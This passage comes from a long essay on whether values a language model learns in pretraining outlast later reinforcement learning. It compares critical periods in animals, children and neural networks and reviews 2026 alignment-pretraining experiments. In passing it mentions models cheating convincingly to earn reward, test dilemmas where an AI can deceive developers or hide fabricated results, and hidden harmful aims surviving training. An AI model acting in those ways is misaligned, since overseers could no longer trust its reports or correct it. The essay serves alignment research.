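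These causes call for different remedies. Raising the learning rate would help a learner whose rate has fallen too far, but not one who never encounters the relevant evidence. Clearer evidence would help a learner who misreads what they see. An entrenched learner has to rebuild what depends on the old belief, or find a way to change the belief without disrupting what depends on it.

### When a window ought to close

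Biologists have used similar calculations to ask when natural selection should favour a sensitive period. *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* explains that a sensitive period is a possible result of these models, not an assumption. It emerges if animals reproduce best when early cues about their surroundings affect their development more than later cues do.

Fawcett and Frankenhuis (2015), in *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, argue that in fairly stable surroundings plasticity should decline with age, because an older animal already knows more. But they identify four things that can change this pattern: how often useful signs appear, how informative they are, how much an animal gains by using them, and how harmful or difficult it is to adjust. An animal that joins a new group may again become uncertain about how strong it is compared with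 its neighbours, in which case its plasticity should rise again.

They also describe a model by Frankenhuis and Panchanathan in which a young animal lives in either a safe or a dangerous place and doesn't know which. At each step, it can either look for another sign of where it is or build part of a body suited to one of the two places. The best strategy is to look first and then build. Animals that see consistent signs start building sooner and lose their plasticity earlier. Early signs matter most because they determine what the animal does with its limited time to grow.

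The result depends on the surroundings staying the same. In *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods* (2021), Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan kept the surroundings stable but let the signs become more or less reliable with age. Sensitive periods in the middle or later part of development evolved only if the signs became more reliable. In *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment* (2022), the same researchers let the surroundings change during each of ten steps of development. The animals could not undo parts they had built, but they could start building the other kind.

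To measure plasticity, the researchers simulated pairs of identical twins, separated them at different ages, gave them opposite signs from then on and compared them as adults. In some conditions, the best strategy ignored experience. Whenever it did use experience, the animals remained plastic until the end of development and were often most plastic near the end, because the latest signs were the best guide to adult life.

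If these models apply to people, attachment and values should have different sensitive periods, as Greenough and colleagues' classification also suggests. A group's rules, and a person's place in the group, can change between infancy and adulthood, whereas an infant's need for a caregiver does not vary in this way. Under the models, people should therefore stay open to new values into adolescence, or be most open then, which fits the evidence that values settle between the middle teens and about thirty.

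The fit is only suggestive because the models are about traits such as armour and foraging. More importantly, adults in the 2022 model cannot adjust at all, so its finding that critical periods do not evolve applies only to the time before maturity. It is not evidence about whether adults should remain open to change. Adults' inability to adjust also explains one of the model's odder results, that the best strategy was to ignore experience when adulthood was twice as long as development and one kind of surroundings was more common. People have long adult lives too, but they keep learning throughout them.

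The models also cast doubt on a popular explanation of early adversity, that a harsh childhood prepares someone for a harsh adult world. In *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, Frankenhuis and Walasek (2019) conclude that this would benefit a long-lived species only if conditions stayed very similar for decades and early signs of them were very accurate. An alternative is that the child's body adapts to its own poorer health. Macaques in Southeast Asian forests can't predict adult food supplies from those of their infancy, yet infants that receive less energy because their mothers are stressed grow faster, apparently so that they can breed sooner. Deprivation can therefore have a lasting effect without teaching the child anything about other people.

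Natural selection could explain why brains follow a timetable, but it has never acted on language models. If neural networks also have sensitive periods, the cause must lie in how they learn or in how developers train them.

### Blurred images

The best-known evidence for a sensitive period in artificial networks comes from *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017). They trained networks to recognise objects in small photographs and imitated a cataract by blurring the photographs at the start of training. They then trained every network on sharp photographs for another 160 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Networks that had seen blurred photographs for more than 40 to 60 epochs never caught up with those that had seen only sharp ones, and their error rates were up to three times as high.

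In that experiment, as in the studies of adopted children, age and length of deprivation varied together, because a longer blur also ended later. Achille and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the blur always lasted 40 epochs but started at different points in training. It did the most harm when it started around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it started late. Wiesel similarly found that the same amount of deprivation affected monkeys differently at different ages.

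The lasting harm also depended on the kind of deprivation. Networks that first saw photographs upside down, or learned the wrong name for every category, recovered fully. Replacing the photographs with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues explain that the networks learned nothing about photographs from noise, but wrongly learned from blurred images that photographs contain no fine detail. Normal networks relied mostly on their middle layers. Networks that saw blurred images for too long came to rely on their upper layers instead, and their middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after the photographs became sharp.

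*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found that temporarily blurring one of two image inputs did more lasting harm to deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports a similar result in networks whose learning is simple enough to analyse mathematically. Two pathways in the network compete, much as two eyes do, and an early fault in one affects everything the network learns afterwards. These networks have no biochemistry, so learning alone can produce a sensitive period.

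It is less clear how permanent the effect is. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the main result using a learning rate that fell by 3% each epoch, so after 140 epochs of blur, a network began its recovery at about a seventieth of the original rate. When Pawlak reset the rate to its starting value, the gap almost disappeared. In a related experiment, training first on only 1,000 clear images also left a lasting handicap, and resetting the rate removed it completely. The falling learning rate therefore caused much of the damage that had looked irreversible.

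Achille and colleagues had anticipated this objection and found a window even with a constant learning rate. But they set that rate at 0.001, a fiftieth of their main network's usual starting rate. Their result shows that a window can appear without a falling rate, but it might not appear at a constant rate high enough for the network to reorganise itself.

Resetting the rate has a drawback, because large updates also change the rest of the network. It worked less well when Pawlak blurred only some categories of object. The network then confused those categories with the others, and the fault was harder to notice because overall accuracy could remain high. A developer who wanted to correct one bad disposition in a language model might face a similar choice between a gentle correction that leaves some of the disposition in place and a strong one that changes other things too.

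### Languages learned and lost

Language provides a closer comparison with people, because children who move to a new country often lose their first language, while adults rarely do. Constantinescu and colleagues tested whether text models behave the same way. They trained two small, older designs, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on English and either German or Finnish, varying the order but keeping the amount of each language the same.

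The models showed neither human pattern. Those that started English late did about as well in it as those that learned both languages from the beginning, or better. And once training on the first language stopped, the models forgot nearly all of it. Mixing some of the first language into the later training protected it, but going through the first language 48 times instead of six did not.

The human pattern appeared only when the researchers added a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for the first language. The models then retained more of that language and learned the new one less well. In effect, the researchers had to set when the network would become harder to change. Their results refute the claim that successful learning always produces a critical period, but leave open whether it sometimes does.

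In *Lost but not erased* (2026), Plantinga, Moore and colleagues imitated international adoption with networks that turn recorded speech into text, to study what remains after a language is forgotten. Adoptees often lose their birth language completely, yet Korean-born adults who grew up in Sweden or the Netherlands relearned Korean sounds unusually fast, though they had no such advantage in grammar.

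In the main example, the network learned German from recordings until it got about 14% of words wrong, and was then trained only on French. Within 4,000 updates, its German was almost as poor as it would have been without using the recording at all. It learned French as well as a network never trained on German, getting 93.6% of word pieces right against 93.7%. But it still organised German speech slightly more like a German network than a French-only network did. These traces of German were almost entirely in the lowest four of its 12 sound-processing layers, which detect features of the sound before the network identifies vowels and consonants.

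The traces helped the network relearn German. It reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a network that had only learned French. It also took 12.8% fewer steps than a network that had switched from English to French, so early practice with just any second language does not explain the advantage. Swapping the lowest layers with those of the French-only network reduced the advantage more than swapping any other group of layers.

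Plantinga and colleagues kept the learning rate from falling late in training, as it usually does, so frozen weights do not explain why the traces survived. They attribute the traces to entrenchment. In their view, later layers rely on the low-level sound features, so changing those features would disturb everything above them, whereas little depends on a high-level category.

The experiment supports this account but doesn't establish it. The researchers showed where the traces were and that they helped with relearning, but did not measure how much damage changing the lowest layers would have done. French and German share many sounds, so the old features may have survived simply because they also worked for French and training put no pressure on them to change. The amount of early German also had an effect that a simple account of entrenchment wouldn't predict. In three of the four language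 pairs tested, the trace was strongest after a moderate amount of early training and weakened slightly with more.

Most importantly, the early language did not prevent the late one from taking over. The network performed like an ordinary speaker of French. For premise 3, this is a case where early learning persisted inside the network even though its behaviour changed almost completely.

A network can also lose some of its ability to learn anything new. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained text models on eight languages in rotation for up to 48 rounds. After each round, they tested how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Most of the models improved at first, but all of them eventually became slightly worse at learning it. The smallest declined from the first round, while one with 83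 million parameters began to decline only after the seventh. They reset the learning rate before each language, so a falling learning rate did not cause the decline. They saw the same decline in the three smaller models they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so it does not depend on abrupt changes of language.

Larger models kept their plasticity for longer. If the trend continues, a model with a billion parameters would begin to lose it after about 1.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and one with seven billion after about nine trillion. These figures are extrapolations, because the largest model in the study had only 314 million parameters. Still, very long pretraining might make every kind of late training a little less effective. That would give some support to premise 4, but what the model learned first would be no harder to change than what it learned in the middle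 of pretraining.

### If values are late additions, and if they are foundations

Plantinga and colleagues' account suggests that values are easy to change if they are high-level. A value such as honesty requires concepts of belief, speech and deception, so in that sense it comes late, as word categories do in a speech network. The networks that learned the wrong names for objects already distinguished ships from dogs, so to learn the right names they only had to connect those distinctions to different answers. Similarly, if a language model already distinguishes an honest reply from a flattering one, late training may only need to change which one it tends to give.

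In this picture, the foundations are the moral concepts that a model acquires in pretraining, and their order of priority could still change later. An early preference might still leave a trace. A model that learned to flatter before late training made it honest could return to flattery with less encouragement than a model that had never flattered anyone, just as the speech network relearned German quickly. None of these studies tested this for values, but if it is true, good behaviour after training is weak evidence that the old preference has gone.

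However, an abstract value can affect a great deal of later learning, whereas few other computations use the most abstract categories in a speech network, which come at the end. A child who cares about other people learns to apologise, keep secrets and choose friends partly because she cares. If later learning depends on concern for others in this way, changing that concern at thirty would disturb many habits and relationships. Something similar could happen in a model if much of its later training passed through an early character, as *Models Can't Remember Their Training, Neither Can You* proposes.

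Entrenchment would then protect the value only if changing it caused errors in the model's current training, because training doesn't otherwise preserve old learning. The speech network lost its German words because the French recordings never required them, while the text models kept their first language when training on it continued. An early value would be safest if late training still rewarded many abilities that depended on it. If late training rewarded something else entirely, the value and whatever depended on it could fade together.

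A value with many connections may even be easier to change. On Marks and colleagues' account, training on insecure code had such broad effects because the network only had to switch from one existing character to another. A person who gives up a lifelong concern for others has no comparable character to switch to. If Marks and colleagues are right, broad effects from a small amount of training are a sign that a disposition is connected to many others, but not that it resists change.

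Researchers could test for entrenchment by giving two identical models the same value early in training. One model would then spend a long period learning tasks that require the value, while the other spent equally long learning unrelated tasks. Researchers would then give both models the same reward for the opposite value while the models kept practising those tasks. If the first model needed more reward to change, and both learned an unrelated preference equally fast, the difference would come from what the first model had learned that depended on the value.

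## Whether childhood is a fair comparison for pretraining

Entrenchment could happen in any learner, so it gives premise 4 some support without any appeal to childhood. The comparison with childhood is supposed to add that people's later lives are a guide to what reinforcement learning does to a pretrained model. For that, pretraining has to resemble the early years and reinforcement learning has to resemble the years that follow, which is more than a general resemblance between training a network and human learning.

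### The case for the comparison

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the brain as two systems. A large learning system, built in much the same way in people and squirrels, acquires most skills. A mostly innate steering system supplies the reward signals that direct the learning system. Beavers, for example, might find it rewarding to pick up sticks. On this account, people learn to deceive each other and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their rewards differ. Language models are roughly similar, since pretraining produces a general text predictor and a comparatively simple reward then directs its behavior.

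In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that human learning is a better comparison for training than evolution is. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people pursue many other things, and some researchers infer that trained models will also end up with aims their developers did not intend. Pope replies that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, through genes that build a brain and its reward circuits, and that a person's values come from what that brain learns during life. Training adjusts a network's weights directly, as a lifetime of learning adjusts a brain, and both have far more adjustable parts than the genome. Humanity also evolved only once, whereas billions of people have grown up, and researchers can observe them and even intervene.

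Pope adds that evolution could not have made people value genetic fitness, because no ancestral human had the concept and so had no thoughts about it for reward to strengthen. People come to value things they can easily form a concept of, such as dogs. If he is right, late training starts from a good position, because a pretrained model already has concepts of honesty and kindness for reward to act on.

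But this shows only that a lifetime is a better comparison than evolution, not that it is a good one. Pope at first gave evidence from human learning about 60% of the weight, evidence from evolution 4%, and other sources the rest. He later added that he had shifted "quite a lot" towards results from machine learning. He also compares all of training with all the learning in a person's life, and gives no reason to match pretraining with the first years of life.

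One of his examples does suggest that values resist reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed someone they loved. Their values are safe from the reward because they can choose not to press the button. If they pressed it by accident, the pleasure might well change them, as addictive drugs change people. In reinforcement learning, developers choose the tasks and the rewards, so a model has this protection only if its existing values keep it from ever trying the rewarded behaviour.

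Belrose and Pope use the comparison to argue that late training should work. In their essay "AI is easy to control", which Byrnes quotes at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they observe that parents can shape a child only from outside, with role models, rewards and punishments, and that most people still absorb their culture's values fairly well. They argue that developers should have more control than parents because they can adjust every weight in a network. "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system," they write. Belrose explains in a comment on Byrnes's post that this just means developers update the network's circuits directly. Aydin and colleagues start from much the same comparison and conclude that late training comes too late, so the comparison by itself settles very little.

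### Reward from birth and reward afterwards

Byrnes thinks innate drives make most people want to be kind and fit in. He considers the claim that parents shape children into good adults almost as absurd as the claim that parents give children four-chambered hearts. He makes an exception for parents who starve a child, expose it to lead or cut it off from all human contact.

These drives act from birth, while the child is learning everything else, and they influence what the child learns from. A toddler who enjoys playing with other children gets thousands of hours of practice at getting on with them. By the time she starts school, reward has already strengthened some of her ways of treating people and weakened others. A pretrained model has learned to imitate both honest and dishonest characters, and no reward has yet favoured one over the other. Reward that comes late may therefore have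 less to undo in a model than in a child.

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, the alignment researcher Scott Viteri plays down such innate differences. He argues that training data and procedure will matter more than hardware or design in a sufficiently capable AI, and that alignment researchers should try to be good parents. Byrnes replied in the comments with the example of a chess program. Placed in a house with a loving family, the program would wander about until it found a board and then play against itself for ten years. He argued that a network that learned only by predicting what a video camera recorded would not have a childhood either. When the mother said "How are", it would finish her sentence. If it had an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore it, because the signal doesn't help to predict the video.

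Viteri conceded that programmers have to supply something, but thought it could be as little as a way for the model to act and then learn from what it observes. Byrnes thinks a human-like childhood needs human-like drives, and he says in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that writing code that would produce good social motives is an unsolved problem.

Aydin and colleagues' proposal to raise models faces the same difficulty. They would rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single "I" who reads *Moby Dick*, hears from a grandfather that people are kind to those who are kind to them, and progresses from simple definitions of honesty to dilemmas in medicine and law. Unlike a real child, the model would have only the grandfather's words, without any desire for his approval.

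But a model may not need to want anything, because, as Byrnes points out, people imitate one another because they want to, whereas a pretrained model imitates text automatically. A written upbringing could therefore work more reliably on a model than a real one does on a child, who may rebel. The drawback is that no drive would maintain the character if later training favoured a different one. Aydin and colleagues hope that linking all the model's knowledge and skills to the "I" would make its values hard to separate from its abilities, which amounts to relying on entrenchment.

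Aydin and colleagues would have existing models rewrite the text, since those models behave well as long as nobody is trying to trick them. The models got their good behaviour from post-training, so the plan implies that late training can produce values good enough to teach. Their complaint is that such values are easy to dislodge.

### A learning rate that developers choose

A developer can raise a network's learning rate by changing a setting, whereas a parent has no way to make a teenager as impressionable as a toddler. Aydin and colleagues suggest that the window for shaping a model's values may close before developers start working on them, because the model has by then formed its deepest patterns of reasoning. This is again entrenchment rather than a low learning rate.

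Developers deliberately create some of the resistance to change in late training. During reinforcement learning, they often penalise a model for answering too differently from the version they started with, because large changes can damage its other abilities. A similar penalty made text models retain their first language in Constantinescu and colleagues' experiments, but it applied to particular weights rather than to the model's answers.

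A defender of premise 4 can reply that developers have good reasons for these settings. A company won't badly damage a model's programming skills to make it slightly more honest, so an early value could survive all the training the company is willing to use. That would count as resistance, but its strength would depend on how much the company was willing to lose, and the company could reduce the loss by mixing programming tasks into the late training. So when gentle training fails to shift a value, that is evidence about the settings as much as about the network. Studies of people don't have this problem, because nobody chooses how plastic an adult's brain will be.

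### Missing care and abundant text

The Romanian children lacked care that nearly every human infant gets. Pretraining, by contrast, gives a model an enormous amount of material, including stories, arguments about right and wrong, and records of people helping and cheating each other. If the deprivation studies show what happens when expected experience never arrives, they provide little evidence about a learner that has had an excess of it.

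An ordinary, somewhat chaotic upbringing would be a closer match for pretraining, and the evidence that such an upbringing has lasting effects is much weaker. Applying the adoptees' difficulties to language models therefore means generalising from the one kind of childhood that even Byrnes agrees can do lasting harm.

However, Aydin and colleagues note that a model in pretraining reads countless conversations but never takes part in one, and they think people learn empathy and trust by taking part. Nobody in the text reacts to what the model has done. Abundant but misleading input can also do more harm than missing input, as Achille and colleagues found when they compared blurred photographs with random noise. Text full of flattery might similarly teach a model that flattery is normal.

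These replies defend the comparison but change what it compares. If pretraining does harm, it would do so through what the text taught the model, so the relevant human evidence is about indoctrination and ordinary family influence. A closer counterpart to growing up in an institution would be pretraining on text from which researchers had removed every example of people caring for one another. They could then test whether late training supplied what was missing, and how much late training that took.

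### How much reinforcement learning models now get

Pretraining was easier to compare to childhood when reinforcement learning was a brief final stage, like teaching manners to an adult. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from increasing pretraining about a millionfold, but developers have since shifted towards large amounts of reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so all its gains for 18 months came from post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares the resources now needed for complete post-training at the frontier with those needed for pretraining at the beginning of 2023.

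Figures that Anthropic released on 4 December 2026 show how much this stage can change a model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 on the index to o3's 149. Small gaps mean little, because the companies measure pretraining on different data and the index scores come from different test settings. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned that limits on pretraining alone could push developers towards still more reinforcement learning, with possible risks for alignment.

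Leading developers seldom say what share of training compute goes to reinforcement learning. The clearest case is Composer 1.5, Cursor's programming model. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that it used more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining the base model. Composer 1.5 is a specialised product, and a general assistant may have a very different balance.

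Reinforcement learning's share of training also depends on whether one counts calculations or chip time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time writing out attempts. At the midpoints of those ranges, each calculation takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning. If 28% of a model's training calculations went to reinforcement learning, the best share for the largest model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, reinforcement learning would take up about 44% of the chip time.

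Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's values have changed, though. Pretraining on a 10,000-token text corrects the model's prediction at every token, while a pass-or-fail reward for an attempt of the same length gives only one signal. Much of the new reinforcement learning also rewards correct code and mathematics. *Helpfulness Hurts* found that training on coding left a model's compassion for animals intact, so a developer could double this kind of training and barely change that value. The growth of reinforcement learning makes it more plausible that late training is substantial enough to alter a model's values, but whether it does depends on what the training rewards.

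### Drives that stay the same for life

Adults' values change slowly, perhaps because the same drives keep rewarding them rather than because the values became fixed at some point. Byrnes's account of lifelong learning in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* suggests this explanation. He thinks that people's inner sense of reward is innate, and that it differs from person to person partly for genetic reasons. Puberty changes some drives, but many others presumably stay much the same from childhood to old age.

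Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measured how far someone puts honesty before approval. A ten-year-old girl scores 20 because flattery works well in her home, but her own drives favour 80. Each year her score moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 80. Her brother's score became fixed at 78 when he was ten. In the last column, something changes at 50 so that reward now favours 20.

| | At 10 | At 40 | At 50 | At 60, after the change |
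|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister, held in place by reward | 20 | 77 | 79 | 41 |
| Brother, fixed in childhood | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |

Surveys at ages 40 and 50 would find both of them very stable. The difference shows only when the reward changes, and by then the sister's childhood has almost no influence on her score.

If steady reward keeps human values in place, then a new reward applied late should change a language model's early values, because nothing comparable maintains them once pretraining ends. In that case, it is a mistake to infer from adults' stable values that late reinforcement learning will fail.

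The evidence from people may underestimate how much a model's values can change. The Romanian adoptees and the East Germans of 1990 kept their innate drives when their surroundings changed. Reinforcement learning gives a model new rewards, which is more like changing an adult's innate drives. Byrnes makes the related point that training on human feedback captures adult preferences, such as a developed sense of humour, and has little to do with the drives behind them.

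The reversal also depends on whether a developer's reward acts more like a drive or like a parent's praise. Byrnes gives three reasons praise is weak. It comes perhaps a few times a day, while a child who enjoys defiant thoughts might be rewarded for them 3,000 times. The child may not care about praise. And parents can't see what the child is thinking, so they may praise a child who misbehaved without getting caught. Reinforcement learning avoids the first two weaknesses because it can score every attempt and each score feeds directly into the weights. But it shares the third when it scores only the final answer, because a model that cheats convincingly can then earn the reward meant for honest work.

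Constant drives can't fully explain why human values are stable. Upbringing still had some influence on the political attitudes of adoptees over 30, and people with broadly similar drives hold very different values in different societies. Byrnes can answer that the same drives reward different behaviour depending on whom people are with. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that people find it normal for values to change over the years because of an innate "Approval Reward". If people have an innate desire for approval, their values should stay stable while they have the approval of the same friends and shift when their friends change. This fits what happened to the women of Bennington College.

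A reader who commented on the earlier post raised a stronger objection. There are so many possible ways to live that a lifetime may be too short to reach one very different from where a person started, even if nothing prevents it. Early experience would then matter because it determines which rewards a person ever encounters, even if the person remains changeable. Hubinger makes a similar point about behaviours that a model never tries. But developers can get round this more easily than parents can, by first fine-tuning the model on examples of the behaviour and then rewarding that behaviour.

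Byrnes does not apply his account of people to language models. When he replied to Belrose and Pope, he thought that reinforcement learning was just a fine-tuning step and that most of a model's inclinations came from pretraining. He also holds that brains have a built-in distinction between expecting something and wanting it, and that language models lack this distinction. Belrose denies that the distinction is clean even in brains. If Byrnes is right, a late reward might change what a model does without creating anything like a human motive, but the reversed prediction requires only that the model's choices change.

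### The version of the argument that survives

A narrower version of premise 4 holds without the comparison to childhood. Values from pretraining will tend to outlast late training if the reward doesn't push them to change, or if changing them would damage abilities that late training still rewards. The reward doesn't push a value to change if the model never tries the alternative, or if the value doesn't affect any scored answer.

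Belrose and Pope would dispute the case of a value that makes no difference. They argue that training would dismantle a secret plan to harm people, because the circuits behind it could do more useful work. Byrnes objects that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without acting on it or losing it. He guesses that brains edit desires by a cruder method than gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. Belrose asks why anyone should expect the human reward system to erase every secret desire. Plantinga and colleagues' speech network did keep traces of German after it had stopped using the language. Those traces may have remained useful for French, however, whereas a hidden aim might not be useful for anything.

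Under this version, a value is not protected if late training penalises it often, in many settings and on the model's own attempts. This version is also compatible with B, the claim that a pretrained network remains open to change, although that openness would come from how networks learn, not from any likeness to adults. If a model learned in pretraining to flatter people, late training could stop it from flattering patients and novelists, but it might still flatter people in a kind of conversation unlike any training task.

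## Experiments on when values enter a language model

Researchers can give networks the same experience at different stages of training and compare the results, as Wiesel did with monkeys at different ages. They can also copy a trained network and treat each copy differently. In 2026, several teams varied when a model read text expressing particular values, or what kind of training followed. These experiments test the argument's conclusion directly, so they don't depend on whether pretraining resembles childhood.

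### The same text early or late

The experiment closest to Wiesel's design is *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), an attempt to carry out Aydin and colleagues' proposal to train a model on chosen values from the start of training. The researchers used a language model to write short first-person comments on about a tenth of the documents in a training set. Each comment judged the preceding text by a written list of principles, which the researchers call a constitution. About half of the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless, so that a model trained on it would also voice its values when nothing had gone wrong.

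The team then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining, another on the same comments only in midtraining, and a third on them at both stages. Two comparison models were trained without the comments, and for one of these the researchers also blocked learning from harmful documents. The first two models were trained on exactly the same set of tokens, so neither had more exposure to the comments. The researchers then gave every model identical fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, whose answers they had rewritten to match the comments.

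To measure values, the team used dilemmas unlike anything in the training. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. This sets truthfulness against care. A model's choices across many such dilemmas give its ranking of 16 values, which is close to the meaning of "value" used here. The models that had read the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The late model and the two that had never read any comments ranked learning and creativity highest.

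Some dilemmas also had a misaligned option, such as deceiving people. The early model preferred this option about 19 percentage points less often than the late model and about 18 points less often than an ordinary model. The late comments therefore apparently did not improve these choices.

The early model's lead over the late one was much smaller, only about 4 points, in a second set of models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training. Even the early model there had the same priorities as the untreated ones. Minder and colleagues conclude that the benefit of starting early grows with scale, but they compared only two scales, which differed in both model size and amount of training text. They also trained one model per condition, so luck could account for part of any difference. Because small models often hedge or refuse when they answer in their own words, the researchers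 compared the probabilities each model gave to the options, which may not match what it would do.

*Alignment Pretraining* reports a much smaller advantage for an early start. Tice's team generated news stories, research papers, lectures and film plots in which an AI has a chance to misbehave, for example by deceiving its developers, and declines. The team included these documents throughout the 550 billion tokens used to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and they made up about 1% of the text. Before post-training, this model chose the misaligned option on 9% of the questions that the documents covered, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary text. On questions from AI safety textbooks, for which the team had generated no documents, the figures were 6% and 40%.

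After post-training, the model that had read the documents throughout chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time. A model that read about a tenth as many, all in a short extra stage after midtraining, chose it 15.2% of the time. A two-point difference between single models could easily be chance. The late documents had a larger effect before post-training but lost more of it afterwards, which weakly suggests that early learning was more durable. However, the early model had read far more documents, which could also explain this.

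When Tice and colleagues spread documents about badly behaved AIs throughout training, the model ended up less misaligned after post-training than one trained on ordinary text. A lasting increase in misalignment appeared only when they concentrated the documents near the end of pretraining. If the earliest text simply had the most lasting effect, we would expect the opposite result.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, often got the best results when they introduced safety material partway through pretraining. They compare this to the way people learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety material included harmful documents rewritten to explain the harm and examples of an assistant declining harmful requests. One model trained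 on this material from the beginning. Others trained on only harmless text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, or for all of it.

When the models generated text in the usual way, those that started at 20% or 60% complied least often with harmful requests. Before post-training, the model that had read only harmless text complied most often, perhaps because it had never learned what made such requests harmful. After extra fine-tuning on mathematics, a start at about 20% worked best. But the earliest start worked best when the researchers used a method that discards possible continuations the model itself flags as probably harmful. The same models therefore seemed to have different sensitive periods depending on how the researchers generated text from them. Similarly, the apparent start of the sensitive period in the kitten's visual cortex depended on which score researchers used.

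### Why the timing studies disagree

The table sets out the main differences.

| Study | Added text | Equal amounts early and late? | What the test measured | Best time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | First-person comments based on principles | Yes | Choices in unfamiliar dilemmas | The beginning |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Stories and articles about AIs that behave well | No, about ten times as much with an early start | Choices in situations like those in the documents | The beginning, by a small margin |
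| Sam and colleagues | Harmful text rewritten with explanations, and refusals | No, more with an earlier start | Compliance with harmful requests | Usually after 20% to 60% |

The unequal amounts can't explain why an early start helped so much more in one study. The early models got more material only in the two experiments where their lead was small or absent. Sam and colleagues also point out that more of their safety material did not consistently produce safer models. Scale is not a good explanation either. Tice's models were larger than Minder's and trained on slightly more text, so if an early start always mattered more in larger models, it should have given Tice's models at least as big a lead.

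Differences between the tests may explain more. For each of 2,671 questions, Tice and colleagues had generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose well. A model could do well on these questions by recalling what AIs do in such cases, and recent training on such documents is enough for that. The drug-trial dilemma requires something more general. However, late comments also had little effect on a multiple-choice test of the constitution itself, which was much closer to what the comments taught, so an unfamiliar test can be only part of the reason.

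The stories and the comments also teach different things. A story describes one decision, whereas the comments show the same character reacting to millions of documents on every sort of subject. A general way of reacting plausibly takes longer to learn than a set of examples. Results from the small models give this some support. When the researchers wrote the comments in the third person, the early model scored little better than an untreated one on the constitution test, so the first-person voice seems to have mattered.

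Another possible explanation is the learning rate. Minder's midtraining was the cooldown, the final phase of pretraining, when developers lower the rate, so the late comments had less and less effect on the weights. Tice's team raised the rate again for midtraining, and documents added only at that stage brought most of the benefit. A falling rate caused much of the apparent critical period in Pawlak's experiments with blurred images, and it may have done the same in Minder's.

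The late model also learned from the comments under different conditions. It had already learned from the annotated documents during pretraining, and in midtraining it saw them again only as context while it was trained to predict the comments. The early model learned each document and its comment together. In one small-scale test, Minder and colleagues trained an early model to predict the comments but not the harmful documents around them, and its advantage on the constitution test nearly vanished. The early model may therefore have benefited from learning about harm and the right reaction to it at the same time, which is easier when the comments are introduced early. The small test doesn't establish this, because its model never learned from the harmful documents at all, while the late model did.

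### Early values that depended on late training

The early model needed the right fine-tuning to show its values. When Minder and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the same questions but the original answers, which did not resemble the comments, the early model's advantage on the risk dilemmas largely disappeared. They call the missing step "persona binding", in which fine-tuning connects the assistant to the character the model learned in pretraining. Without it, the assistant may take its values from somewhere else. This fits Marks and colleagues' account of post-training as a choice among existing characters.

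When the fine-tuning did match, the early model had still learned things from pretraining that the fine-tuning could not have taught it. The researchers removed every fine-tuning conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited the missing articles about a fifth as often as it did after the full fine-tuning, while an ordinary model never cited them. Citing a rule shows that a model knows the rule more than that it is committed to it. The researchers got better evidence about values by varying the proportion of safety conversations in the fine-tuning from none to 60%. This made little difference to results on the dilemmas, and the early models stayed ahead throughout.

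Minder and colleagues conclude from these results that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". Their experiments covered only one style of fine-tuning, on small models, which is too narrow a basis for such a general claim. Other work suggests that late training can have more influence. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models and, before fine-tuning, trained them on documents about the principles an assistant should follow. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which principles their documents discussed. Documents added after pretraining can therefore determine what a model learns from fine-tuning, at least when the two stages are designed to fit together.

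### What survives further fine-tuning

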